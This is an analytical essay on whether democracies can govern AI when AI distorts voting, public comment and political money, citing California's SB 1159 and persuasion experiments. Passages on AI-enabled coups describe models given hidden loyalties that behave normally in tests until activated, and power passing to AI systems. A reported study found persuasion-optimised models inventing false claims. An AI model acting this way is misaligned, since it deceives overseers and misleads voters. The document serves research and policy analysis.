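# Governing AI Democratically When AI Threatens Democracy: The Circularity Problem

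## The problem and the steps of the argument

Democracies control new technologies through elections, legislatures, regulators and public consultation. Artificial intelligence can affect all of these by changing what voters believe, imitating the letters citizens send to officials, and enriching the companies that pay for campaigns. The circularity problem is the claim that democratic control of AI depends on processes that AI itself can distort. An early explicit use of the word "circularity" appears in *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Knight Institute in 2022. The legal scholars Aziz Huq and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar used it there to describe how AI systems shape the political preferences of the same public that has to regulate them, though they did not consider the problem fatal to democratic regulation.

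### A bill in California

In 2026 the California legislature took up Senate Bill 1159, which concerns AI in public consultation. The bill stems from a June 2025 vote by the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California. The board voted 7 to 5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received over 20,000 emails opposing the plan, though it usually gets a handful of comments on an item. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) that a public affairs consultant took credit and said he had used CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the emails.

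CiviClick denies that it used AI in that campaign, and its chief executive would not explain how the comments were produced. The emails may have been generated in bulk by AI or forged by older methods, and the legislature had to act without knowing which.

SB 1159 makes it unlawful to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also frees agencies from treating messages from bots as messages from people. Cities and counties supported it. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026), two civil-liberties groups opposed it because they feared that officials would have to guess who is human, and could refuse a real person's records request by claiming the person was a bot. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 0 and the Senate agreed to the final text 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159*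 (2026). It became law on 30 September.

All this happened in an election year, when Californians were watching AI-made campaign videos. Jackson's *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* described a viral one that cast the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman. Politicians who wanted to restrict such material also had a stake in it. The WSJ Free Expression opinion piece *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* pointed out that two California Democrats were backing a federal bill against deceptive AI advertisements after such advertisements had helped two Republican challengers in their state.

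Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on the state's legislative races. "Technology" is defined broadly here, with big donors including Uber and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. The money did not enter the candidates' own accounts, since outside groups may spend without limit only if they do not coordinate with a campaign.

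The case is an imperfect example. The suspect emails went to an air-quality board rather than the legislature. The donors said they were concerned about the growing volume of state regulation in general, and the industry had little fear of SB 1159, which CiviClick and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, both endorsed. Still, in the same few months, a legislature was writing rules for AI, voters were watching AI-made videos, public comments of doubtful origin were being submitted, and companies that build AI were helping to finance a campaign.

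### Three channels

It helps to keep the videos, the emails and the money apart, because they do harm in different ways and call for different evidence.

In the *opinion channel*, AI affects what citizens believe and want. Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fabricated recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to talk about rigging the vote, and he lost. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), the political scientist David Altman counts this among electoral shocks that "can be traced back to AI-driven interference", but says only that it "potentially" swayed the result. His caution is right, because the candidate's defeat does not show that the recording caused it. If effects of this kind are real, though, they create a special difficulty for AI policy, because citizens' preferences about AI would be *endogenous*, meaning partly produced by AI itself. A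 vote on AI would then partly measure AI's influence.

In the *voice channel*, AI changes what officials hear from citizens through letters, comments and polls, even if citizens' opinions stay the same. In August 2026 a campaign group's website offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was suing to stop the film studio Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. One user typed fourteen words thanking him for trying to block the merger. The site's AI tool returned a letter in the user's name that urged Bonta to drop his opposition and included a memory of unemployment that the user had never described. The user, who told the story in The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, did not send the letter, but someone in a hurry might have.

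Fake comments predate this sort of tool. According to the same article, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. AI makes it easy to word each fake comment differently, so that thousands of them look like the views of many people and are harder for a clerk to spot than copies of one letter.

In the *power channel*, AI gives its owners, or the state, money, leverage or independence from citizens. The race for California's 67th Assembly District is an example. Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, led her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her campaign's own polling. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him between 9 April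 and the June primary, and that most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat. Briceño says the money beat her, but a losing candidate has reason to say that, and one race cannot settle whether she is right.

The power channel can work without an AI system writing anything, as when Meta pays for an ordinary leaflet. With governments, the concern is less about money than about dependence. A government that could hand the work of clerks, inspectors and police to machines would need less cooperation from the people who do that work now, and those people could no longer restrain it by refusing.

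### The four premises

To say that AI "damages" a democratic process, one needs an account of what the process is for. Here the standard is *democratic accountability*: the power of citizens to learn what officials and companies do, to judge it, and to reward, punish or replace those responsible. A process is damaged to the extent that citizens lose that power. The argument then runs:

1. AI can damage democratic processes.
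2. Legitimate control of AI must come through those processes.
3. Without control, the damage grows.
4. Damaged processes control AI worse.

Therefore delay lowers the chance of control.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, while premise 2 is mostly a claim about what makes power legitimate. The conclusion depends on all four. If premise 2 is false, someone outside the damaged processes could step in. If premise 3 is false, the damage hinders regulation but does not get worse. If premise 4 is false, the damage may be deplorable but does not affect the prospects of regulation. The argument also tacitly assumes that control, once adopted, reduces the damage. A badly drafted statute might not, and opponents of SB 1159 thought that bill would itself shut some citizens out.

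Much loose argument relies on the word "can" in Premise 1. The conclusion requires that AI does damage democracy, or at least soon will, since damage that never happens cannot grow. Controlled experiments, in which researchers expose some people to AI persuasion and compare them with others, are the right evidence that AI can do damage. They cannot establish that it does damage elections and consultations as people actually run them. Establishing that requires observation of real campaigns and real comment files, along with records of spending and lobbying for the power channel.

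Premise 2 rests on political theory, so no experiment could prove it. The argument is that rules on AI bind everyone, so everyone should have a say in them, and a company or panel of experts would have no right to impose even excellent rules. But the premise also raises a factual question about how much "those processes" covers. Courts, electoral commissions and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot are arguably democratic institutions too, and they may be less exposed than a legislature to floods of comments or campaign money. Their track record bears on whether premise 2 limits control to the most vulnerable institutions or allows others to exercise it.

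Premise 3 needs evidence over time, and a rising trend alone is not enough. Spending on California's legislative races rose from $74.2 million in 2022 to more than $128 million by late October 2026, according to Johnson and Kimelman's figures. But that total includes every kind of donor, and it does not show how AI regulation would have changed it. Damage can also shrink without any new AI law. The Bay Area's air-quality agency, which also received a disputed letter campaign, has indicated that it may stop taking comments by email and use a web form instead. Voters may similarly learn to discount videos. The premise therefore depends on whether AI's effects grow faster than people and institutions adapt, and the answer could differ from one channel to the next.

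Premise 4 is the hardest to test. The ideal test would compare legislatures that AI has damaged more with those it has damaged less, to see which regulate AI better. Researchers have only surveys of what the public wants and records of which bills pass, and a gap between the two can have many causes. For example, California enacted three laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and legal challenges blocked two of them, so the failure of control there is no sign that AI had corrupted the lawmakers. Damage can also lead to more control. The legislature acted on AI in public comment because of the suspect emails to the air board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Premise 4 holds only where the damage weakens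 control more than the backlash strengthens it, which seems most likely when the damage is hard to see.

### A closed circle or a drag

People use "circularity" to mean two different things. On the *strong version*, democratic control of AI must fail because AI distorts the processes that would have to exercise that control. On the *weak version*, the distortion leaves control possible but makes it harder over time, so delay becomes more harmful.

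Let *p* be the chance that a democracy adopts and enforces effective rules in a given year, if it has not already done so. In the strong version of the problem *p* is zero, while in the weak version it is above zero but falling. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20% in the first year and falls by a quarter every year after that. The chance that the democracy ever adopts and enforces such rules is then about 57%. If it makes no attempt in the first two years, while *p* keeps falling, that chance drops to about 37%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that the weak version is still serious, since even a modest yearly decline in *p* can leave a large chance that control never comes.

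Democracies do pass AI laws, which seems to refute the strong version. California's governor signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). A defender of the strong version could reply that these are the laws the industry was willing to accept, and there is some support for this. One of the 22 removes private citizens' right to sue over certain kinds of website tracking, and an AI advocacy vendor supported SB 1159, which passed unanimously. A better test would be whether democracies can pass and enforce a law that the largest AI companies fight hard.

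But this reply means the strong version is no longer an empirical claim, because if any law that passes counts as one the industry tolerated, no law could ever count against it. The strong version is also a poor guide to action, because if control must fail, there is no reason to attempt it early rather than late. The weak version gives a reason to hurry, even to someone who thinks control is unlikely to succeed.

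### Capture and slow law

Two familiar complaints about regulation sound like the circularity problem. The first is *capture*, in which a public decision process regularly serves a narrow interest instead of the public it answers to. Ordinarily, an industry wins over the agency that supervises it through lobbying or the promise of later jobs. The remedy comes from outside the agency, when journalists expose the capture, voters get angry, and the legislature rewrites the agency's mandate. Circularity threatens this remedy too, because AI can affect what voters believe and what legislators hear.

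Circularity can also arise without anyone taking over a public body. Vacaville, a Californian city, has been getting AI-generated requests for public records, and its vice mayor says they slow its answers to other residents' legitimate requests. In Britain, a couple who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application built Objector, a service that drafts objections for other people in minutes. If enough people use such tools, they can overload a process designed for the pace at which people write letters. Some of these users, such as people with disabilities, may be taking part for the first time.

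The circularity problem still overlaps with capture, most of all in the power channel. When Google and Meta pay for campaigns, they do what oil companies and trade unions have long done. On its own, this risks ordinary capture by a rich industry. It becomes circular when the industry is rich enough to matter because of AI, or when the money works alongside distorted opinion and comment so that the usual correctives fail together.

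The other complaint is that law is slow. Roger Niello, a Republican state senator, made it at the March hearing on SB 1159, when he said that technology "will always outpace the development of defenses" against its bad effects. One could say the same of drones or new drugs. Slowness alone doesn't reduce lawmakers' ability to regulate. In the arithmetic above, *p* stays at 20% every year, so lawmakers gain control sooner or later, and a two-year delay adds two years of harm without lowering the eventual chance of success.

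The difference matters for actual proposals. In December 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked a provision in a proposed federal AI law that would override state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, objecting that states could not respond to new risks in the meantime (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If law is merely slow, the states could resume regulating in the fourth year with the same prospects as before, but if the four premises hold and Congress has put nothing effective in place by then, their prospects would be worse.

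## Theory: whether the circle can be escaped

The claim that delay lowers the chance of control holds only if control was possible to begin with. Some critics of digital technology doubt that it was. They argue that if AI has helped to form what the public wants, the public has no independent will for a regulator to carry out. Huq and Cuéllar considered this doubt in their Knight Institute essay and judged it less serious than more mundane obstacles inside government.

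### Two kinds of barrier

They call the more mundane obstacles institutional barriers. The cost of computing power has fallen so quickly that the technology changes while officials are still learning about it. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so no single agency could supervise every use of it. The United States already divides authority among federal agencies, states and courts. Each of these bodies needs its own experts, and states or cities short of money may struggle to hire them. Technology companies lobby hard against tighter rules. Many people in Washington also believe that AI research is giving China an edge, so calls for restraint can sound like proposals to let China win.

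The harm is also hard to see from any one case. In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraudulent unemployment claims, and it falsely accused 40,000 residents. Each of them could see one mistake, but recognizing that the system itself was failing required looking across all the cases.

Most of these barriers would slow the regulation of any fast-moving industry, so they show only that law is slow. Lobbying comes closer to a circle, because profits from AI can pay for it. So does the rivalry with China, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more a government fears falling behind and the less it wants to restrain its own companies.

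Huq and Cuéllar call the deeper doubt "ontological" because it concerns what kind of thing a citizen's preference is. Its best-known advocate is the social critic Shoshana Zuboff, who argues that digital companies collect intimate information about people and use it to steer what they want and do. The doubt can be about deception. Philip Howard, a scholar of political technology, estimated from the Vote Leave campaign's spending before the Brexit referendum that its targeted advertising may have changed eight million votes, though spending is a poor measure of changed minds. The doubt can also be about power, where the worry is that a few owners of technology decide which options everyone else regards as worth considering, even if nobody lies.

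They reply with three arguments. First, no preference was ever free of social, state or market pressure, so there were no pure preferences for AI to spoil. Second, influence is not control, since a person who sees a conspiracy theory in her Facebook feed can still look for other news. Third, older forms of government had the same circularity. Public schools, for example, help form the voters who later decide how to run them, and nobody concludes that a democracy cannot govern its schools.

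### When the regulated party does the persuading

This reply refutes the claim that democratic control is impossible, but it is less successful as reassurance, because an influence can have precedents and still be much larger than any of them. Huq and Cuéllar wrote in January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and their main example was Facebook's news feed.

Influence over individuals can also add up to control over a result, even when every voter keeps the capacity for independent judgment. Suppose 52% of voters favor a strict AI law, and its opponents persuade one supporter in twenty to switch sides. Support falls to 49.4% and the law fails, though the voters who switched may have thought carefully before changing their minds.

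For that to happen, the influence has to favor one side, and low cost alone doesn't ensure that. If a company can produce a thousand arguments against a law for the price of one, so can the campaign for the law. Cheap persuasion may even help the poorer side more.

Personal influence is a harder case. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) found that none of the three studies then available had detected a significant advantage for AI messages tailored to the recipient over untailored ones. Models have changed a great deal since, but even if tailoring still adds no persuasive force, journalists and opponents can't rebut what an AI assistant tells one person in private the way they can rebut an advertisement that everyone sees. That person may not think to check it either, because it did not look like advocacy.

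Ownership matters most. There are precedents here too, since newspapers report on proposals to regulate newspapers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Democracies eventually restricted smoking, as Huq and Cuéllar's view would suggest, but the very long delay supports the weak version of the circularity problem. A tobacco company had to buy space in other people's newspapers, whereas an AI company already runs the service that people may consult about AI regulation. Whether any company tilts the answers is a question of fact, and a company that did so would risk exposure. But its influence would be at once cheap, private and one-sided, so the comparison with schools and newspapers would not be very reassuring.

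Huq and Cuéllar would escape the circle by educating and mobilizing the public. They want the law to make companies and agencies disclose what their AI systems do to people, rather than how the software works. They also want the law to prompt people to consider their *second-order preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Someone who clicks on every outrageous headline may still wish to be a well-informed citizen, and a democracy can appeal to that wish to counter the habit. AI could shape second-order preferences too, though perhaps more slowly.

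Some of the mobilization they have in mind comes from technology workers, who have used walkouts and go-slows to challenge their employers' projects. Those protests had an unusually large effect because engineers hold a privileged position in their companies. If AI takes over much of the engineering, such protests will offer less of a way out of the circle.

### Aligning AI to opinions it helped to form

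Some AI developers have asked the public how their models should handle contested questions. This is one way to pursue *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, argues that alignment makes sense only if AI does not itself substantially shape those values. Otherwise it becomes "recursive and incoherent, i.e., AI aligning with itself". He makes the same point about AI tools for collective decision-making. Even a well-designed procedure produces results that mean little if AI largely produced the opinions that go into it.

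A small model shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose support for strict AI regulation is measured from 0 to 100, and the public starts at 70 while a popular assistant's answers start at 40. Each year the public moves a tenth of the way toward the assistant, and the developer surveys the public and moves the assistant a twentieth of the way toward it. The two eventually meet at 50, after the public has moved 20 points and the assistant 10. A developer who measured only the gap would report better alignment every year and miss that most of the change came from the public. In general, if the public closes a fraction *a* of the gap each year and the assistant a fraction *b*, they meet at (70*b* + 40*a*) / (*a* + *b*).

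"Incoherent" is probably too strong a word for this. An opinion that someone adopts after hearing a sound argument from a machine is still their own. But agreement between the model and the public is no longer evidence that the developer listened. Researchers could recover some of that evidence by tracking whose opinions changed, for instance by comparing people who use the assistant with people who don't, but the two groups would differ in other ways and would talk to each other.

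Wihbey adds a problem he calls *epistemic anachronism*. AI models learn from records of the past, while democratic politics often depends on knowledge and preferences that people have not yet expressed. An official who consulted a model about public opinion instead of asking the public could miss that opinion was starting to change.

Huq and Cuéllar would object that Wihbey's "organic" opinions, those that machines have not substantially shaped, are a myth, like any other pure preference. But Wihbey grants that AI will modify people's values to some extent even under ideal conditions, so they disagree about how much influence is too much. The answer depends partly on what one thinks democracy is for. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, argues that language models can undermine the knowledge on which democracy relies, especially under theories of democracy that go beyond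 a minimal one. A minimalist, who asks only that voters can remove a government, can accept a good deal of AI influence on opinion. Democratic accountability requires more, because citizens must also be able to judge what officials and companies have done.

### The state-capacity paradox

Even if the public's preferences are sound enough to act on, someone has to enforce them. Huq and Cuéllar see a "troublesome paradox" in this. Regulating AI requires stronger public institutions, but a state that becomes good at deploying and controlling AI can turn it on its own citizens. China has done so by using facial recognition and automated content moderation to suppress dissent.

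Huq and Cuéllar argue that the paradox disappears if the state already has technical skill and the rule of law already constrains it when it first confronts AI. But states cannot choose when this happens, because it depends on how fast the technology develops and spreads. In China, AI arrived at a convenient time for those who wanted to consolidate one-party rule. Huq and Cuéllar leave readers to judge how well prepared the United States was.

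The paradox is weaker than it first appears, because regulating AI takes different capacities from using it on people. A regulator needs staff who can test a model, read a company's records and impose a fine, but it doesn't need a network of cameras. A democracy could therefore build up its inspectors without building up its police. But a later government can merge the two. Militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it, carries a similar risk, since whoever wins the next election inherits the power to restrict.

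*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that when a government buys AI from private companies, it transfers authority over values from elected officials to developers, because developers build rules about acceptable behavior into their models. If this is right, a state could gain power over its citizens while becoming more dependent on the companies it is supposed to regulate.

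### A state that needs its citizens less

In the paradox, the danger is that a government gains new powers. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that it loses old needs. Applied to the state, their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens can vote them out, and partly because governments need citizens' labor, taxes and military service.
2. AI could do much of the work, generate much of the tax revenue, and carry out much of the policing and fighting.
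3. A government would then lose less by ignoring its citizens.
4. Elections could continue, but voters would have less leverage behind their votes.
5. The loss would spread, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence both policy and public opinion.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the state's practical need for its citizens because nobody has ever seen a state without that need. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their populations drove the growth of more responsive institutions. A government that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a willing army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep his guards content, unless he can replace them with AI systems he controls.

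The public can lose influence without anyone planning it. A tax office automates because it saves money, and an army buys autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, and the public may enjoy lower crime and better services while its influence declines.

The closest thing to evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their populations. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become more autonomous from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) develops the comparison, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the error matters to the comparison because the Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Their people lack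 accountable government more than income. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and it remained one. That fits Huq and Cuéllar's view that the outcome depends on a state's condition beforehand, and it suggests that a government's source of income does not by itself determine what kind of government it is.

*Position* recommends a tax on AI use, which governments should pass "preemptively", before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The proposal faces the circularity problem because it relies on the same governments whose incentives AI threatens. A government that depended on this tax for revenue would also be a rentier state of just the kind that the argument warns against. The tax could replace workers' lost income, but something else would have to replace their leverage, such as a legal entitlement that the government could not easily withdraw.

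### Would people not resist?

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They reply that people might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies would by then be using their growing wealth to influence both the state and the culture in which people decide what is worth resisting.

Checks and balances may not offer a way out either. The economy, the state and culture do restrain one another, but harm can also spread from one to another, and an attempt at restraint may just move the problem. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from the proceeds. That would correct an economic failure, but people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would have little need for their work or taxes.

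The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument treats society as driven by technology. It includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that would reduce it. The result is a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he considers historically implausible. People respond to what they believe a technology will do, often before it has done it, by forming coalitions and making demands on politicians. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

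Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they give reasons why it might fail, including AI surveillance that lets a government predict and shut down protest before it takes effect. But those reasons don't establish how often resistance would fail, and the American voters for whom AI weighed heavily in the midterms were not passively accepting disempowerment. Jedlička's argument also has a gap, since opposition to AI can be intense without producing any lasting law. To rebut the argument for gradual disempowerment, he would need to show that opposition leads to control, and his paper's historical analogies are meant only to illustrate possibilities.

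Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that citizens can start losing leverage over governments well before AI can do nearly every job, because AI is already changing how hard it is to take part in public life and to oversee officials. A strike, for instance, loses force as soon as managers can keep essential services running without the strikers, even if humans still do most other jobs. An early loss of leverage could leave democracies less time to prepare.

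### Fewer accomplices

Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that nobody intends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same dependence on human cooperation but considers people who set out to seize power. A coup has always needed many participants. Soldiers have to move, officials have to obey, and enough of them have to keep the secret. Any of them can refuse, and fear of this deters plotters. AI that could do their work would remove this protection.

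Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this might happen. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone with access to a model's development could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests and in official use until it was time to act. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

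A skeptic can answer that force remains physical. As long as people drive the tanks and guard the parliament, they can refuse, and a group with superior software would face rivals with nearly equal software. Both points hold for now, but the first weakens as armies automate, and the second fails if one developer gets far ahead. Jedlička's appeal to public opposition is also weaker here than against a gradual decline, because coup plotters aim to succeed before opposition can organize. Kulveit and colleagues have a different reservation about the focus on small groups, which is that power could also pass to AI systems themselves, with no human group in charge.

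The proposed safeguards include rules against using AI in this way, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems, so that no one group has them to itself. These safeguards run into the circularity problem because heads of government and AI companies would have to adopt the rules that restrain them. The third safeguard also complicates efforts to strengthen the state. If a country took its best AI away from private companies and gave it to a single ministry, it would reduce the companies' power but concentrate power in the ministry.

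### When taking part becomes easy

If legislatures are vulnerable to money and governments to temptation, citizens might bypass both. In some countries and American states, they can propose a law, gather signatures and put it to a popular vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* is about how AI affects this route. Altman, who has long studied direct democracy, regards citizen-initiated votes as a safety valve that lets people act on grievances between elections. He thinks they work this way only where citizens deliberate, civil society is strong and people trust the process.

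AI makes such votes easier to bring about. Campaigners once needed lawyers to draft a proposal that would survive in court, and now a language model can write a draft in seconds. Software can pick out the voters most likely to sign a petition and send volunteers to their doors. AI can also show each voter a different argument, such as one about pensions for a pensioner and one about the climate for a young environmentalist. Participation rises, but Altman fears that legitimacy falls, because voters who have heard different arguments have not debated with one another. The losing side may also doubt that the result reflects what people really think.

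The old obstacles limited democracy by restricting initiatives to well-organized groups with professional lawyers, so a tool that opens the process to everyone else is a democratic gain. But the obstacles also provided information, because a petition that took thousands of volunteers many weekends showed that thousands of people cared. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the same point about public comments. Officials have learned to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign of knowledge and commitment, but such a letter means little once AI can write one for anyone. Officials could then misjudge public opinion even if an agency verified that every letter came from a real person.

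Altman's evidence is weaker than his argument. His detailed account of a referendum on mass deportation won with AI is fiction, set in 2029. His real cases of hasty popular votes are a 2025 consultation in Hungary on Ukraine's accession to the European Union and a 2024 referendum in Qatar that abolished legislative elections. Governments organized both, and neither needed AI. They do illustrate why he wants a compulsory period of public debate after an initiative qualifies and before the vote, but that period would matter just as much without AI. He also writes that campaigns using AI would have an "insurmountable advantage", though no side could keep such an advantage once its opponents had the same tools.

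When a legislature will not act to control AI, the natural recourse is a popular initiative. An initiative avoids the lobbyists, but it exposes the question to the opinion channel more directly than any other procedure, because the voters' view on polling day becomes law. A citizen who distrusts both routes has to judge which is more distorted in practice.

### How strong the loop is

That question of size comes up in all these arguments. Huq and Cuéllar say that influence falls short of control, and Wihbey says that too much influence makes alignment meaningless. Both could be right, at different levels of influence. Kulveit and colleagues list forces that increase the damage, while Jedlička lists forces that reduce it.

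Suppose that the damage AI does to democratic processes grows by a fraction *g* each year, through the mechanisms that reinforce it, and shrinks by a fraction *r* as people adapt and fight back. Next year's damage is then (1 + *g* − *r*) times this year's. If *g* is 10% and *r* is 5%, the damage doubles in about fourteen years. If *g* is 5% and *r* is 10%, it halves in about the same time. The same mechanisms, supported by the same reasons, operate in both cases. Theory can show that *g* is above zero, which is enough to make the circle possible, but finding out whether *g* is larger than *r* requires measuring what AI does to voters, officials and laws.

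## Controlled experiments: AI that persuades voters and imitates citizens

Researchers measure how AI affects voters' opinions by randomly assigning people either to talk with an AI system that argues for a position or to have a comparison conversation. The effect on an election also depends on how many people have such conversations and what else they hear.

### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against people with a record of persuading others. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They paid 6,923 people to hold text conversations online. In three of their four studies, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner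 was either a person or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than the comparison chat did. The table gives the corresponding figure for each group of humans, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
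|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

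The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who came back spent another eight hours with a tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

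The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

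That finding also limits the result. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, which also stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. A real campaign would not have that restriction. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Still, 1.9 points is a large lasting effect for one short chat. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, though a vote is probably harder to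 change than an opinion about a policy.

In the fourth study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. So the AI changed behavior as well as stated opinion, though giving away part of a bonus just received is a low-stakes act. When participants faced the same choice again four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

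### Facts, true and false

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had pointed to the same mechanism. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, covering 707 issues in all. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and techniques from doorstep canvassing were less persuasive than that basic instruction.

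They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most, and used it to pick the best of a dozen or more drafts at each turn. With this help, a small, freely available model moved opinion by about nine points instead of six, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Campaigns both for and against AI regulation could therefore use persuasive AI. Developers' choices also mattered a great deal. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently, and outsiders cannot see how the training differed.

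Tailoring mattered less than many people feared. Giving a model information about the participant added about 0.4 points. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. This agrees with the Hackenburg team's result on tailoring but not with their result on conversation, which in their larger study was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message.

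Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they compared with those of professionals, and rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves didn't seem to make the AI more persuasive, since one model that they told to fabricate information made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, a senior author of the study, gave a likelier explanation for the drop in accuracy in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. He said that a model pressed for more and more evidence runs out of true claims and starts inventing false ones.

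Participants in the 2026 trials were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the partner had lied to them.

This affects whether persuasion counts as damage. Someone who changes her mind after learning true and relevant facts can better judge officials and companies, which improves democratic accountability, but someone who has absorbed 37 claims and can't tell which are false may be worse off. The answer will differ between models, because some in the 2026 trials were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. It also depends on what the AI replaces, since campaign leaflets are sometimes inaccurate too.

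### Candidates in three countries

Opinions on single policies may be easy to change because many people don't hold them strongly. Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, tested whether chatbots could change people's choices between candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

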